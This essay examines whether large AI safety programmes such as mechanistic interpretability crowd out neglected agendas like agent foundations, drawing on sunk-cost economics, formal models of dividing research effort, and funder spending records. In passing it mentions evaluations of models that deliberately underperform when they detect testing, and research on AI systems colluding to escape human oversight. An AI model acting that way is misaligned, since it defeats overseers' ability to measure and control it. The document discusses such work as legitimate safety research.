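# Do large AI safety programmes crowd out neglected alignment research?

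## What the crowding-out argument claims

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they grow more capable. It is divided into research agendas, each with its own problem, methods and theory of how success would make AI safer. A few agendas have large teams inside AI companies and a steady flow of grants and newcomers, while others have only a handful of people. Some researchers think the large, visible programmes keep money, people and computing power that smaller agendas could use better, and that they keep them partly because so much has already gone in. Economists call this suspected effect crowding out, which means that one activity gets fewer resources because another gets more. The opposite effect is crowding in, where one activity's growth draws new resources to another.

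In its strongest form, the argument starts with a funder or company backing an agenda early, on thin evidence. The agenda produces papers and demonstrations, so it gets more money and hires more people. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, thinks this kind of selection has steered most of the field towards easy problems. Soon courses train newcomers for the agenda, and senior people's reputations depend on it. When results then disappoint, little changes, because nobody has the job of comparing what another year on the agenda would achieve with what the same people could do elsewhere. A drug would eventually face a clinical trial, but no such trial exists for a method of controlling AI systems more capable than any yet built, so a bad allocation can last. If those systems arrive within a few years, it will be too late to return to the underfunded agendas.

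The usual target is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the neurons and circuits inside a neural network. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that more than a decade of talent and millions of dollars have brought "roughly nonexistent" returns. They describe several techniques that excited people and later failed a check. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a model's decision, yet the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott want this track record to determine how much attention the field gets, rather than the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Hendrycks has a stake in the matter, since the essay recommends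 representation engineering, an approach he helped to develop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also describes later work on models' awareness of being tested that produced a safety-relevant change in behaviour without fully explaining the mechanism.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) state the worry more generally in *Expert Survey*. They write that funders and new researchers without a ranking of priorities may follow the best-known laboratories, "potentially crowding out less-publicized but higher-leverage work". They give this as a reason for surveying experts, but they did not measure the effect.

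### The agendas and who pays for them

Interpretability, in the broad sense, is research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internals. If it succeeded, an engineer could look inside a model for signs of deception instead of trusting its answers. Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave, especially where they could cause harm. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deliberately underperforms when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluations do not make a model safer by themselves. Arb Research, whose 2025 review catalogues the field's active agendas, describes their aim as letting companies and regulators know in time which precautions they need.

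Scalable oversight refers to methods people could use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. It was one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that paper turned philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a former OpenAI researcher, lists three main proposals for scalable oversight by about 2018: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

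Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised agents, their goals and their decisions. Its supporters want to work out what it would mean for a powerful system to be aligned, and which designs cannot work, before anyone has to rely on such a system. It is the standard example of a neglected agenda, and by the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026) it has almost vanished from the safety literature.

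*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a research programme, which has its own goals and assumptions, from a narrower method that several programmes may share. This distinction matters for any claim that programmes are hard to end, because a lab can cut back on a method and still continue the programme. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, but its interpretability team carried on with other methods.

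Support comes from philanthropy, AI companies, governments and venture capital. Philanthropy pays for many of the non-profits, training courses and independent researchers, and the best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb's review and is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers the field, so some of the best descriptions of the field come from work it funds. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams. Governments make grants and run bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, although Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. Venture capitalists need a company to have a product to sell, which favours some agendas over others. Investors valued Goodfire, an interpretability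 start-up, at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, but it is hard to imagine a similar company built on agent foundations.

Nobody divides up the total funding for alignment research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that foundations, governments and companies finance this research without even a shared test of how far each project also advances AI capabilities. If one of them withdraws a dollar, that dollar may have no way to reach another's grantees.

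### Persistence, rivalry and value

The argument contains three separate claims. The persistence claim is that large programmes keep their resources longer than the evidence for them warrants. The rivalry claim is that those resources would otherwise go to smaller agendas. The value claim is that the next dollar or researcher would do more good in a neglected agenda than in a large one.

Suppose a company keeps funding an interpretability team after the evidence has stopped supporting its work, and a small theoretical agenda would make better use of the money, but the company would spend the savings on its products. Persistence and value hold, but rivalry fails, because closing the team wouldn't help the small agenda. Or suppose the company would give the money to the small agenda, but the agenda is small because capable people tried it and got nowhere. Then moving the money would be a loss.

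The role of the persistence claim is less obvious, because rivalry and value together already give a reason to move a dollar today. It explains why funders have not moved it already, as they would have if they had weighed the evidence properly. According to the crowding-out argument, they are attached to what people have already spent. If the real explanation is that they never heard of the small agenda, they need better ways to find such work, and rules for ending large programmes would not solve the problem.

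Rivalry and value also trade off against each other. Let a large programme give up one dollar that would have done *v*<sub>L</sub> of good there. A share *s* of the dollar reaches neglected agendas, where a dollar does *v*<sub>N</sub> of good, and the rest goes to things with no bearing on safety. The move helps only if

*s* × *v*<sub>N</sub> > *v*<sub>L</sub>.

If neglected work is three times as valuable, more than a third of the money has to reach it. If only a tenth does, neglected work has to be more than ten times as valuable. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue at length that *v*<sub>L</sub> is low for mechanistic interpretability, but they don't estimate *s*.

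### Sunk costs and good reasons to persist

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose a project has spent $8 million and needs $2 million more for a 10% chance of a result worth $15 million. The expected value of finishing is 0.10 × $15 million, or $1.5 million, so continuing loses $0.5 million in expectation. The calculation leaves out the $8 million because it is gone either way. At a 20% chance, the expected value is $3 million, so continuing gains $1 million in expectation. The break-even chance is about 13%.

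Even at 20%, the project as a whole was a poor idea, because it cost $10 million for an expected $3 million. Finishing it can still be right, but that depends on what else the remaining $2 million could fund. If a neglected agenda would turn the same money into $5 million of expected value, a net gain of $3 million, a funder who can pay for only one should choose the neglected agenda, even though finishing the project would also produce a net gain.

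Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time anyone objected, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and no sane person would stop the work. The paper calls this reasoning compelling but irrational. However, the plan could succeed even against perfectly rational opponents, because a plant that is nine-tenths complete is cheap to finish, and its future benefits may well outweigh the remaining cost. A research programme that spends quickly can protect itself from cancellation in the same way, without anyone committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

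Trained teams and equipment work this way. If a new team would need $6 million to reach a result that the existing team can reach for $2 million, the $4 million difference is a sound reason to keep the existing team on the problem, provided the problem is still worth solving. Equipment can also be a reason to stop. If the project's chips could do $1 million of useful work for somebody else in the meantime, that cancels the $1 million gain from continuing at a 20% chance.

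McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that information, reputation and limits on time and money often make it rational to respond to past spending. For example, a funder known for dropping grantees after one bad year will struggle to recruit anyone for a ten-year problem. The philosopher Ryan Doody takes the point about reputation further, arguing that people may reasonably honour sunk costs so that their conduct over time makes sense to others and they remain attractive teammates. That may be a fair defence of a researcher, but it is weaker for a funder spending money on the public's behalf, because the funder protects its reputation at the field's expense.

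*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) describes an investor who forgets why a project began. The investor takes heavy past spending as a sign that the project once looked promising, and so becomes keener to finish it. The model also contains an opposite effect that makes the investor less keen, so a funder could be biased towards giving up too early as well as towards continuing because of past spending.

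Results that arrive late make all of this harder to judge. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). One critic replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie later became more hopeful about the agenda, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but Google DeepMind then cut back its work on them. A funder who acted on each of these judgements would have changed direction repeatedly within two years. IESE, a business school, says managers have to distinguish projects like Concorde, a supersonic airliner that never repaid its cost, from projects like the Lisa, an Apple computer that sold badly but whose ideas went into the Macintosh.

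A programme's long life therefore does not by itself establish the persistence claim. Better evidence would be a programme that kept its budget after triggering a stopping rule, a condition the funder sets in advance for ending a project or requiring a new justification for it. Evidence that managers protected projects they had chosen and cut equally promising ones they had inherited would also support the claim. Cuts that promptly follow poor results count against it, as do large programmes that end early, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team, which began with a public pledge of computing power and has no named successor in Arb Research's review.

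### Money, people, computing power and attention

Any of these four things can be in short supply, and the rivalry claim may hold for one and fail for another. In 2023 the field was short of money. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) relayed grantmakers' reports that they had become reluctant to pay for training and recruitment. When money is short, a grant to one group can easily mean a refusal for another. By early 2026 many leaders in the field saw talent as the tighter limit. When it is, a large programme's hiring matters more than its budget.

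On people, Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were about interpretability. The course's organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students chose interpretability partly because they had spent time around people doing it. Segerie also conceded that interpretability is very good at attracting technical people to the field. Some of those recruits would otherwise have done no safety work, which is crowding in. Wentworth thinks the hardest problems need people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. If that is right, most of interpretability's recruits were never available to agent foundations. People can also change fields. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explaining its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), found that its members'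 skills transferred well to neglected problems elsewhere.

Computing power is scarce mainly for work on the largest models. A leading training run in 2025 needed more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer. Safety experiments usually need far fewer, but many require access to a leading company's model, which varies even among the company's own staff. An interpretability team and an oversight team at the same company may compete for chips, while a mathematician working on agent foundations needs hardly any.

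Attention is the hardest of the four to trace. Transformer describes funders and researchers who share offices and social circles, which can let a few ideas dominate the field's priorities. But an agenda can also lose attention because of its own setbacks, without a rival drawing it away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had promoted agent foundations for years, and according to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, many people dismissed every approach of that kind when MIRI more or less declared defeat.

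A shrinking share of the field is weak evidence of crowding out. An agenda that grows from 10 of 50 researchers to 20 of 1,000 falls from 20% of the field to 2%, even though it has doubled in size. It has been crowded out only if it would have had more researchers had the large agendas grown less. Evidence for that could come from a fixed budget in which a large award displaced smaller proposals that reviewers had already approved, or from small agendas that grew when a large programme closed. The case for crowding out would be weaker if the closed programme's budget left safety research, or if the small agendas had already been growing alongside the programme.

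### The value of the next dollar

Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or labour does, as opposed to the average unit. It can be low in a programme with an excellent record if nothing useful is left to buy, and high in one with a poor record that is one experiment away from a result. In a review of the field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens asks where the next dollar or full-time worker would most reduce risk. One of his answers is policy advocacy, which is outside technical research. So even if a dollar should be moved out of a large technical programme, a small technical programme may not be the best place for it.

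If a problem is neglected, meaning that it receives few resources relative to its importance, opportunities that need few extra resources may remain. That does not show that anyone can make progress on them. Tractability measures how much progress a given amount of extra resources would produce, and it depends heavily on the amount. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in an area. They acknowledge that this wording disadvantages slow work. It also disadvantages work that needs a large team, and they suggest that understanding models deeply probably requires larger programmes lasting several years. If so, spreading the same money over many small agendas could leave all of them too small to work.

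The value claim would gain support if modest grants to neglected agendas regularly produced results that other researchers used, and similar grants to large programmes added little. It would lose support if neglected agendas received money and stalled. Most of the evidence is weaker than this because it consists of estimates of what extra money would do. *What just happened?* warns that almost any line of research can look valuable at the margin, because it might help in so many possible futures. The warning is about researchers at large AI companies, but it applies equally to people seeking money for neglected agendas.

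## Formal models of how research effort should be divided

Whether the next researcher would do more good in a small agenda can partly be calculated, and philosophers and economists have built models for doing so. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at the structure by building toy models, and they all agree that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays. They all use X-rays and fail to find the structure, because in this case only the toy models would have worked. The community would have done better if some chemists had used the method with the lower chance of success.

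Kitcher supposes that *n* people working on a method have a chance of success equal to *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>). The number *p* is the method's ceiling, the chance that it would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring it towards that ceiling. The first person adds the most, and each later one adds less. If two methods share the same *k* and *N* people are available, the best number to put on the stronger method is

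*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*.

With ceilings of 0.5 and 0.2 and a *k* of 0.05, the formula assigns 59 out of 100 people to the stronger method. In a community of 18, it assigns everyone to that method. Ignoring an approach can therefore be right for a small field but become a mistake as the field grows.

Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, which lets him add the two methods' chances of success, and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. The first assumption only simplifies the algebra. The second is much more realistic for research into a molecule's structure than for AI alignment, where researchers may disagree for years about whether a method works.

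Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of researchers. If *m* people are enough to bring a method's chance of success to its ceiling, *p*, and *x* is the fraction of them already at work, the chance of success is *p*(3*x*² − 2*x*³). With a ceiling of 0.2 and an *m* of 40, the first ten people bring the chance to about 0.03 and the next ten bring it to 0.10, so the second group adds more than twice as much as the first. Forty people spread evenly over four such agendas produce a combined chance of 0.125, compared with 0.2 if they all work on one. When the whole workforce is no larger than *m*, Kitcher finds that everyone should work on the more promising method.

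### Two agendas and 100 researchers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the shape of these curves. Agenda A has *a* researchers and agenda B has *b*, and the value of each is its chance of solving the problem:

A: 0.5(1 − e<sup>−0.05*a*</sup>)

B: 0.2(1 − e<sup>−0.1*b*</sup>)

A has the higher maximum value, but B gets close to its own maximum with fewer researchers. Suppose 90 researchers work on A and 10 on B. One more researcher in A adds about 0.00027, because A has already reached 99% of its maximum. One more in B adds about 0.0070, about 26 times as much. By the earlier condition for moving a dollar, a transfer out of A would do good even if only about 4% of it reached B.

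The best split is the one at which an extra person adds the same amount to either agenda:

0.025e<sup>−0.05*a*</sup> = 0.02e<sup>−0.1(100 − *a*)</sup>

This gives about 68 researchers in A and 32 in B. The total value rises from about 0.62 to about 0.68, a gain of less than 9%. The factor of 26 applies only to the first researcher who moves, and it shrinks with each additional move. Someone who hears that neglected work is 26 times as valuable may therefore greatly overestimate the gain from a reallocation.

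The result also depends on B's ceiling. If the ceiling is below about 0.008 instead of 0.2, the next researcher does more good in A, even though A is nearly saturated and B has just as few people as before. B's neglect is therefore not enough to show that the next researcher should go there. But a funder would have to be very sure that B is hopeless to choose A. If the funder thinks there is a 90% chance that B's ceiling is zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.2, the expected ceiling is 0.02, which is still above 0.008, so the next researcher should go to B.

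The ratio also depends on how quickly A approaches its ceiling. At a slower rate, with 0.02 instead of 0.05 in the exponent, the ratio at 90/10 falls from 26 to about 4. The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable. If someone trained in A is only a tenth as productive in B as the people already there, the ratio falls from 26 to 2.6. In agent foundations, where Wentworth thinks few people have the right skills, the loss of productivity could be even larger.

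### Competing for credit

Kitcher's second community of chemists consists of "ruthless egoists", who want only the prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive. Some of them therefore choose the weaker method, and the community can end up closer to the best division than one whose members all sincerely follow the evidence.

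The same thing happens in the example. When the split between A and B is 90/10, a researcher in A has about a 0.5% chance of being the one who solves the problem, and a researcher in B has about a 1.3% chance. Researchers who care only about that chance will move from A to B until the split is about 72/28, which is close to the ideal of 68/32. But if a method needs a critical mass of researchers, nobody gains by moving to it alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

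The priority rule gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and very little to anyone close behind. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains the rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes for society's benefit. Once somebody has found a molecule's structure, finding it again adds little, so a system that also rewarded the runner-up would keep too many people in the programme likely to finish second. If Strevens is right, a heavy concentration of people in the most promising programme may be best for society.

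*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that his defence assumes findings will replicate, while the priority rule discourages people from checking them. This objection matters for AI safety. Saliency maps, for example, became popular before they failed a check. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, raise the separate problem that news of a result takes time to spread through a community. If a famous laboratory's news travels faster, researchers have a reason to join it that is unrelated to the merits of its agenda.

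*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who choose among many problems. A researcher who joins a crowded problem receives an average share of its expected reward, but raises the chance of solving it by too little to add that much to the total. The rest of that share comes from a reduction in the other researchers' expected rewards. As a result, too many researchers in the model choose "hot" lines of work, meaning those with a high expected return per researcher, which may simply be the easy ones.

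In a version of their two-researcher case, one problem is worth 3 and the other 1.5. A single researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, while two working on the same one have a 1/2 chance between them. The total expected value is 3/8 × 4.5, or about 1.69, if they split up, and 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, if both take the better problem. But each can expect to earn 0.75 by sharing the better problem and only 0.56 by taking the other, so competing researchers both choose the better one.

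In a simple calculation, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate the loss from this effect at up to about 20%. They think the losses can be much larger once researchers move on to new problems, for two reasons. When one team succeeds, its rivals incur switching costs. Competitors also have no reason to save a good problem for later, although society loses little from the delay.

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds that firms also race towards discoveries that are easy but less valuable, and towards difficult ones if they can keep more of the value. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because they reward what somebody discovered regardless of what people could have discovered instead. The same is true of a funder who judges agendas by their published results.

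Under these models, some overcrowding is likely, but competition for credit does not produce a split close to 90/10 in the example. Something else would have to keep people in A. They might earn a salary whether or not A succeeds, think B's ceiling is very low, or find it hard to move.

### When a visible agenda brings in newcomers

In the models so far, the number of researchers is fixed, an assumption Kitcher himself calls unreasonable. Hopenhayn and Squintani chose a fixed supply on purpose. If the supply were perfectly elastic, so that any opening could attract as many people as it needed, the rivalry claim would be false by assumption because, as they point out, entry into one area would have no connection with entry into another.

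AI safety probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that each time A gains a researcher, its visibility also brings *g* newcomers into the field as a whole. B's staff then changes by *g* − 1. If *g* is 0, every person A gains comes from B. If *g* is 1, B loses nobody, and above 1 it grows. The total value rises when

*g* > 1 − (value of one more researcher in A) / (value of one more researcher in B).

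At 90/10 the right-hand side is about 0.96, so nearly everyone A adds has to be new to the field. With 40 people in A and 10 in B, only a little over half have to be new. The same recruitment drive can therefore help the field while A is growing and harm it once A is nearly saturated.

The table starts from the best split of 100 researchers and lets A grow to 90, with different numbers of newcomers.

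| Researchers in A | Researchers in B | Newcomers to the field | Value of A | Value of B | Total value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 68 | 32 | 0 | 0.483 | 0.192 | 0.675 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.126 | 0.621 |
| 90 | 24 | 14 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.676 |
| 90 | 32 | 22 | 0.494 | 0.192 | 0.686 |
| 90 | 40 | 30 | 0.494 | 0.196 | 0.691 |

Fourteen newcomers are enough to make up for A's growth. B still has eight fewer people than before, so A has crowded it out, but the field as a whole is slightly better off. With more than 22 newcomers, B gains more people from crowding in than it loses from crowding out.

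Newcomers can also change what everyone works on. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6, where inventing either one halves the value of the other. Developing the vaccine first gives 10 + 3 = 13, and developing the treatment first gives 6 + 5 = 11. But when higher rewards attract more firms, each has a smaller chance of winning the later race, so firms care more about winning the first one and turn to the treatment, which is quicker to develop. Bryan and colleagues estimate that in the first half of 2020, 74% more firms would have worked on Covid-19 vaccines under the best allocation. Most of that gap arose because firms could earn only part of a vaccine's value to society, though some of it came from competition to be first. Many newcomers to AI safety who all need an early publication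 could shift the field towards quick projects in the same way, even if no small agenda lost any researchers.

### Settling on one approach too early

Kitcher assumes that his imaginary planner knows how promising each method is. Kevin Zollman models a community that has to find this out as it works. Zollman (2007) adapted a model by two economists, which can be illustrated with a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the doctors don't know that. In each round, every doctor gives many patients whichever drug currently seems better, then updates on the results and on those of any colleagues the doctor is in touch with. Doctors who go back to the old drug stop producing evidence about the new one. If a run of bad luck turns all the doctors away from the new drug at once, nobody ever tries it again.

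In Zollman's model, groups of doctors were more likely to settle on the better drug when they saw fewer of each other's results, although they took longer. When every doctor sees the same misleading data, they can all abandon the new drug at once, but in a sparsely connected group a few don't see it and keep testing. An abandoned research agenda is similar to a drug that everyone has stopped testing, because it no longer produces the results that could revive it.

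Stubborn people can protect a community from this. Kitcher's example is continental drift, which seemed untenable in the 1920s and 1930s because physicists could find no force strong enough to move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, worked on it anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence. He also lists personal investment among the motives that can keep a field diverse. Attachment to past work can therefore preserve a small agenda that everyone else has given up on, although it can also keep 90 people in a programme that needs 68.

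Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model over a much wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helped in only a small part of that range. Zollman had believed that his result held for any settings. He had given the new drug a success rate of 0.501, against 0.5 for the old one. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the advantage of a sparse network fell below two percentage points when the new drug's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, a fully connected group found the better drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. A group arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw the results of only two neighbours, always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

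The effect therefore occurs only when the problem is hard, which in this model means a small group, little data and two options that are difficult to tell apart. Small alignment agendas plausibly meet all three conditions. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some people keep exploring an unpromising option, or set a standard for how much data a community needs before it drops one, than restrict communication between researchers. They also cite a model of communities in which some members try to promote a particular view. More communication helps in that model, which is relevant to a field where large companies publicise their own agendas.

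When the model was changed, a community still needed a period of diversity before making up its mind. This supports pursuing several agendas for a time, but not indefinitely. A community whose members are both isolated and stubborn may never reach a conclusion.

### When past spending is a reason to continue

If the field has already reached 90/10, the best response depends on how much work researchers lose by moving. In the example, the first person to move from A to B adds about 0.0067 to the total, and everyone after that adds less. If the work lost to retraining is more than 0.0067 per person, the field should stay at 90/10, although nobody starting from scratch would choose that split. Economists have measured how much researchers in other sciences lose by changing direction, and the loss can be large.

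One reason McAfee and colleagues give for responding to sunk costs is that past spending carries information, but whether that information favours continuing depends on the project. Heavy past spending on a power plant may mean that little work remains. In an open-ended search, past spending without success is a reason to be more sceptical. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agenda can work at all and, if it can, a 20% chance of success each year. At the start, the chance of success in the coming year is 10%. After five years without success, the chance that the agenda can work has dropped to about 25%, and the chance of success in the next year is about 5%. Alignment agendas look more like open-ended searches than like power plants, so five years already spent on one will usually count against it.

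Limits on money and time are simpler reasons to continue existing work. A funder with $3 million left can finish a project that needs $2 million but can't start one that needs $5 million before it produces anything, even if the second is a better idea. Similarly, someone who expects dangerous AI systems within three years has little use for a new agenda that needs five. Funders can ease the money limit by pooling their budgets, but not the time limit, which favours agendas that already have trained staff. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people also continue projects because of past spending when none of these reasons applies.

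### Safety research, capability research and customers

Unlike the models above, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes a company that could use the same resources for something other than research. This AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, starting with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff" from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A permanent loss of human control becomes more likely as capability rises and less likely as safety research adds to knowledge. A regulator tries to minimise this risk, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any advance is delayed.

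A company can take extra computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not slow capability progress, but taking it from capability research delays each new level of capability. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each level, but the company also spends more months exposed to that level's risks. The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will no longer need when the takeoff ends.

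Extra computing power for safety can come from capability research or from customers. Gan compares the two sources at a point where safety has about 15% of the computing power and customers have 35%. An extra unit for safety reduces the danger 25% more if it comes from capability research. But if, after the takeoff, customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees, they lose about 68% more when the unit comes from capability research than when it comes from them directly, so it is better to take it from customers. If they can use none of it, capability research is the better source. The two sources are equally good when customers receive 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff.

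If customers pay and more of the safety work is done early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan bases these figures on assumed risk judgements, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also makes assumptions about how much extra safety research achieves: half of the learning at the starting level happens without any dedicated computing power, and doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

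Gan treats safety research as a single activity, so the model cannot show whether effort should move from interpretability to agent foundations. It does change the rivalry claim, because when a company gives more computing power to a large safety programme, that power may come from its customers or capability researchers rather than from other safety teams. The claim is most plausible where a company first fixes a total for safety and then lets its safety teams compete for it.

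### What models can and cannot establish

Rosenstock and colleagues describe models like Zollman's as "how-potentially" stories. They identify something that might happen in a real community, which gives researchers a reason to look for it but is weaker than evidence that it does happen. Such models can still be used to show that an argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. The A/B example shows that neither B's neglect nor A's higher ceiling is enough to settle which deserves the next researcher. Since A can crowd out B while the field's total value rises, evidence of crowding out would not by itself show that anyone had made a mistake.

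Nobody knows the ceiling of any alignment agenda or how quickly it responds to extra people, and modest changes in either can reverse the recommendation. Two funders could accept every equation in the example and still disagree about where to send the next researcher, because one puts B's ceiling at 0.2 and the other at 0.005. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know what the last few people hired into each agenda had achieved.

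## What funders' records show

Funders rarely publish what their latest grants achieved, but many publish where the money went. If large programmes take money from small agendas, funding for the small agendas should fall, or at least stop growing, as the large programmes expand. Rising funding for small agendas would make this claim less plausible, but would not refute it.

### Who gives the money

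Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, is one of the 13.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
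| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

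Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and should supply about 54% in 2026. Its giving should more than double, but the other funders' combined giving should grow faster, from about $157 million to $852 million.

Several of these numbers are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026. If it gave nothing this year, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The $200 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had estimated about $350 million by doubling what Longview appeared to have given in the first half of the year.

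Some money also appears in more than one row. Most of Coefficient's funds come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. The rows cover much more than alignment research. They include AI policy and training courses, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare.

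Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for a narrower category: technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient committed $168 million to these in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Part of the growth goes to organisations it already supported. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. We would expect this increase if the persistence claim were true, but also if Epoch had used the earlier money well.

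### Spending by agenda

It is much harder to find out how much of this money goes to interpretability or agent foundations. Coefficient's public database sorts grants by fund and leaves out some of the largest. According to Manifund, the database lists 75 grants from Coefficient's main AI fund so far in 2026, worth $240.6 million. It omits $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for theory-led alignment research, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants also total about $240 million. Anyone who used the database to estimate Coefficient's spending on theory would miss at least the $170 million for Resolution and Tsimerman's institute.

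Many grants also support a whole organisation whose staff work on several agendas. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, describes how Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others backed one non-profit's research and field-building together. Manifund's Trace database combines many funders' records, but AI systems assigned most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that the labels may be wrong.

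In early 2025, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) divided the subject into 21 areas and starred eight that staff were especially eager to fund, such as tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight. It set a high bar for three areas: designing more transparent models, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

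Seven of the 21 areas concerned the transparency of models, where most interpretability research belongs, but only one of the seven had a star. The star went to using interpretability on realistic tasks, because earlier applications had rarely beaten methods that don't use a model's internals. Open Philanthropy also asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied way of finding what a model represents. Steering applicants away from the most popular method suggests that the funder was not attached to its past choices.

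The call was less open to small agendas, since two of the three areas with a high bar are where researchers with a new theoretical agenda would most naturally apply. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. An agenda that nobody on the staff had worked on therefore started at a disadvantage, however valuable it was.

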